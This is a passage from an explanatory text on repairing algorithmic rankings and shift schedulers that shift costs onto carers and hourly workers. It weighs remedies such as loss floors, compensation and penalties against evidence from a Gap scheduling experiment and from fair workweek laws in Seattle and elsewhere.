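Waiting for certainty is expensive for the people losing money. Suppose the courier platform needs another eight weeks to confirm its finding. If the harm is real, the carers lose €7,200 a week, or €57,600 in total, while they wait. Suppose also that the platform could prevent this by giving an average evening score to anyone who says they cannot work evenings, at a cost of €10,000 over the eight weeks. If p is the probability that the harm is real, acting now is worthwhile when

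p × €57,600 > €10,000

which means when p is above about 17%. A z-score cannot supply p, because it ignores how plausible the harm was to begin with. In this case it was quite plausible, since a reward for evening work is likely to hurt people who can't work evenings. So a finding that narrowly misses the threshold for 10,000 descriptions could still justify a temporary exemption.

Removing the reward for everyone would cost the other couriers €88,320 over eight weeks, more than the carers would regain. Even certainty about the harm would not justify this unless the platform gave losses extra weight. Cheap, reversible steps need less evidence than expensive ones. The case for acting early is stronger when people cannot undo the harm, for example if a carer would give up her flat.

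### Choosing a repair

The simplest repair is to remove the weight. This doesn't require knowing who the carers are, but the platform loses whatever the reward achieved.

Another repair is to excuse absences that have an accepted reason, as Deliveroo already did for app failures and accidents. This works for scores that add up over time, such as Glovo's count of deliveries. It would help the courier whose son was in hospital, but she would have to disclose her reason, and it would have to be one of the accepted ones. It wouldn't help the evening carers, because they had no absences to excuse.

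A floor on individual loss protects people without requiring them to give their reasons. The platform could require that no courier's expected weekly pay fall more than €20 below its level under the old ranking. The floor should apply to expected pay rather than actual weekly pay. If weekly pay has a standard deviation of €100, even a courier who gains €12 a week on average would fall below the floor in about 37% of weeks.

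Compensation leaves the ranking alone and pays the people who lose. The table shows what some of these repairs would do if the platform could move money between couriers without changing how they work:

| Repair | Weekly change for each carer | Weekly change for everyone else | Must the platform identify carers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −€90 | +€12.00 | No |
| Remove the evening reward | €0 | €0 | No |
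| Floor at −€20, paid for by the other couriers | −€20 | +€5.91 | No |
| Full compensation, paid for by the other couriers | €0 | +€4.17 | Yes |

The last two rows may be optimistic, because some couriers might stop working evenings for €4 or €6 a week. Compensation can also arrive late. In June 2024, a Jimmy John's sandwich business agreed to pay 853 Seattle workers about $625,000 to settle alleged violations of the city's scheduling, minimum-wage and sick-leave laws, according to *Office of Labor Standards Announces Seventh Anniversary of Seattle's Secure Scheduling Ordinance*. That averages about $730 per worker, which may cover past babysitting bills but can't undo harms such as a missed exam.

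The remaining option is to add a penalty for the omitted harm to the objective. The optimizer then avoids the harm wherever doing so worsens the rest of the objective by less than the penalty. Setting the penalty is difficult because a small change can switch the optimizer from protecting everyone to protecting nobody, as at the depot.

### Steadier schedules at Gap

Some repairs may pay for themselves. Williams and colleagues randomly assigned 19 of 28 Gap stores to a package of new scheduling practices and compared them with the other nine. All 28 already had a policy of posting schedules two weeks ahead and had stopped using on-call shifts. In the 19 stores, managers tried to keep each person's shifts similar from week to week, offered a core group a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours, and let staff swap shifts through an app. Some stores also got extra staff at set times.

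Schedules became only a little steadier. Start or finish times moved by at least 15 minutes on 41% of shifts, against 46% in weeks without the package. Even so, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, a later journal article on the same experiment, found that sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%, so productivity rose by 5.1%. The 2018 report had estimated a 7% rise in median sales. The only out-of-pocket cost was about $31,200 for the extra staff, though this leaves out managers' time. The experiment cannot show which practices helped, because the stores adopted them together.

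The fall in labour saved Gap money but may have hurt its staff. Employees averaged 16.6 scheduled hours a week under the package and 17.7 without it, and about half of the part-timers wanted more hours.

### Seattle's price on late changes

Since July 2017, Seattle has in effect made large retail and food-service employers pay for some of the burdens on workers that schedulers omit. These employers must post schedules 14 days ahead, and they owe an extra hour's pay for changing a shift's timing and half pay for hours they cut. Workers may refuse an opening shift that starts less than ten hours after a closing one, and they earn time and a half if they accept it.

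Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Seattle's Secure Scheduling Ordinance*, surveyed Seattle workers before the law and two years after it began, and compared them with workers at the same companies in other cities. The law increased the share of workers with two weeks' notice by 10 percentage points and reduced the share whose shift times were changed by 9 points. The share who slept well rose by 10 points, and the share with material hardship, such as hunger or trouble paying for housing, fell by 10 points. Psychological distress did not change. The survey recruited volunteers through social media and reached only 441 covered workers after the law, so these estimates are less certain than the figures suggest.

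Making employers pay for schedule changes doesn't guarantee workers a steady schedule. Susan Lambert, who studied how managers applied the law, told Fortune (2021) that employers can either stick to the posted schedule or change it and pay. The extra pay is also the same whether a worker is happy to stay late or has a child waiting at a nursery.

Managers also avoided the price in other ways. *Seattle's Secure Scheduling Ordinance* (Lambert, Haley and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 21 Seattle managers in summer 2022, only ten of whom said they knew about the law. Some managers asked for "volunteers" to go home early and wrongly believed that they then owed nothing for the lost hours. A clothing-store manager described asking staff who had an exam or other plans that day. Some of them were probably glad to leave, but the practice meant that people with outside commitments lost hours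 without compensation, and they are a group the law might be expected to protect.

Building the rule into the software seems to help. Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers’ and managers’ experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement* reports that compliance in Seattle was most likely to last where companies' scheduling and payroll systems monitored it automatically.

### Checking whether the cost has moved

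Repairing a ranking can shift losses to other people, because one courier can move up only if another moves down. Spreading a loss can still be worthwhile, though. Fully compensating the carers would take €7.83 a week from each of the other 920 couriers and still leave those couriers better off than under the old ranking. The total to be shared isn't always fixed, either. Sales grew at Gap, and in the overbooking study, one objective removed the racial gap in waiting times at similar overall efficiency.

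In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) give a formal test for whether a less harmful rule exists. For yes-or-no decisions about two groups, they test whether another rule could improve accuracy for either group, or fairness, without worsening any of these measures. If so, the operator can improve the rule without a trade-off between the groups on those measures. The method needs data on who belongs to which group, so the courier platform would first have to ask a sample of couriers about their caring duties.

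After a repair, the operator can list everyone's gains and losses against the original baseline again and search for a new group of losers. It should also estimate the effect separately for people outside the group the repair was meant to help. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) develops bounds on the effect for both groups at once.

Williams and colleagues made some of these checks at Gap. Initial analyses suggested that the core group's extra hours did not come from other part-timers. Experienced staff gained the most stability, but less experienced staff did not lose any. Store managers took on some of the burden instead. One manager did the work alone rather than call staff in at 2 a.m., which an analysis limited to hourly staff would miss.

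Averages can hide this kind of transfer. In *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?*, Schneider, Bruey and Harknett (2026) review nine studies of scheduling laws, including three that Schneider and Harknett co-wrote, and find no conclusive evidence that the laws reduced total hours or employment. But one of the studies, by Gruber, suggests that Oregon's law slightly reduced women's hours and employment while increasing men's. Managers may have seen men as easier to schedule within the rules. The effect appeared in only some of Gruber's models, and the data included workers whom the law didn't cover. Another study found 12% less new hiring in Philadelphia. Any harm from that would have fallen on people who were never hired.

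The design of a penalty affects who bears its cost. New York's law for fast-food workers penalizes employers both for cutting shifts and for adding them. The Upjohn Institute's *Do fair workweek laws affect labor markets?* explains that the first penalty encourages employers to schedule fewer people and the second to schedule more, and it reports no effect on total employment.

Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez looked for such transfers across the five places they studied. They found no sign that employers had cut wages or benefits, and the share of workers with children rose slightly. This is some evidence that employers did not respond by avoiding parents, although a survey of people with jobs cannot count applicants whom employers turned away.

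They estimated that working time fell by 0.37 hours a week. The fall was not statistically significant, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 1.8 hours to a gain of about one. Losing 1.8 hours would cut a typical week's pay by around 5%. An operator checking its own repair could decide beforehand what average loss it would accept, such as half an hour a week, and keep collecting data until it can rule out a larger one.
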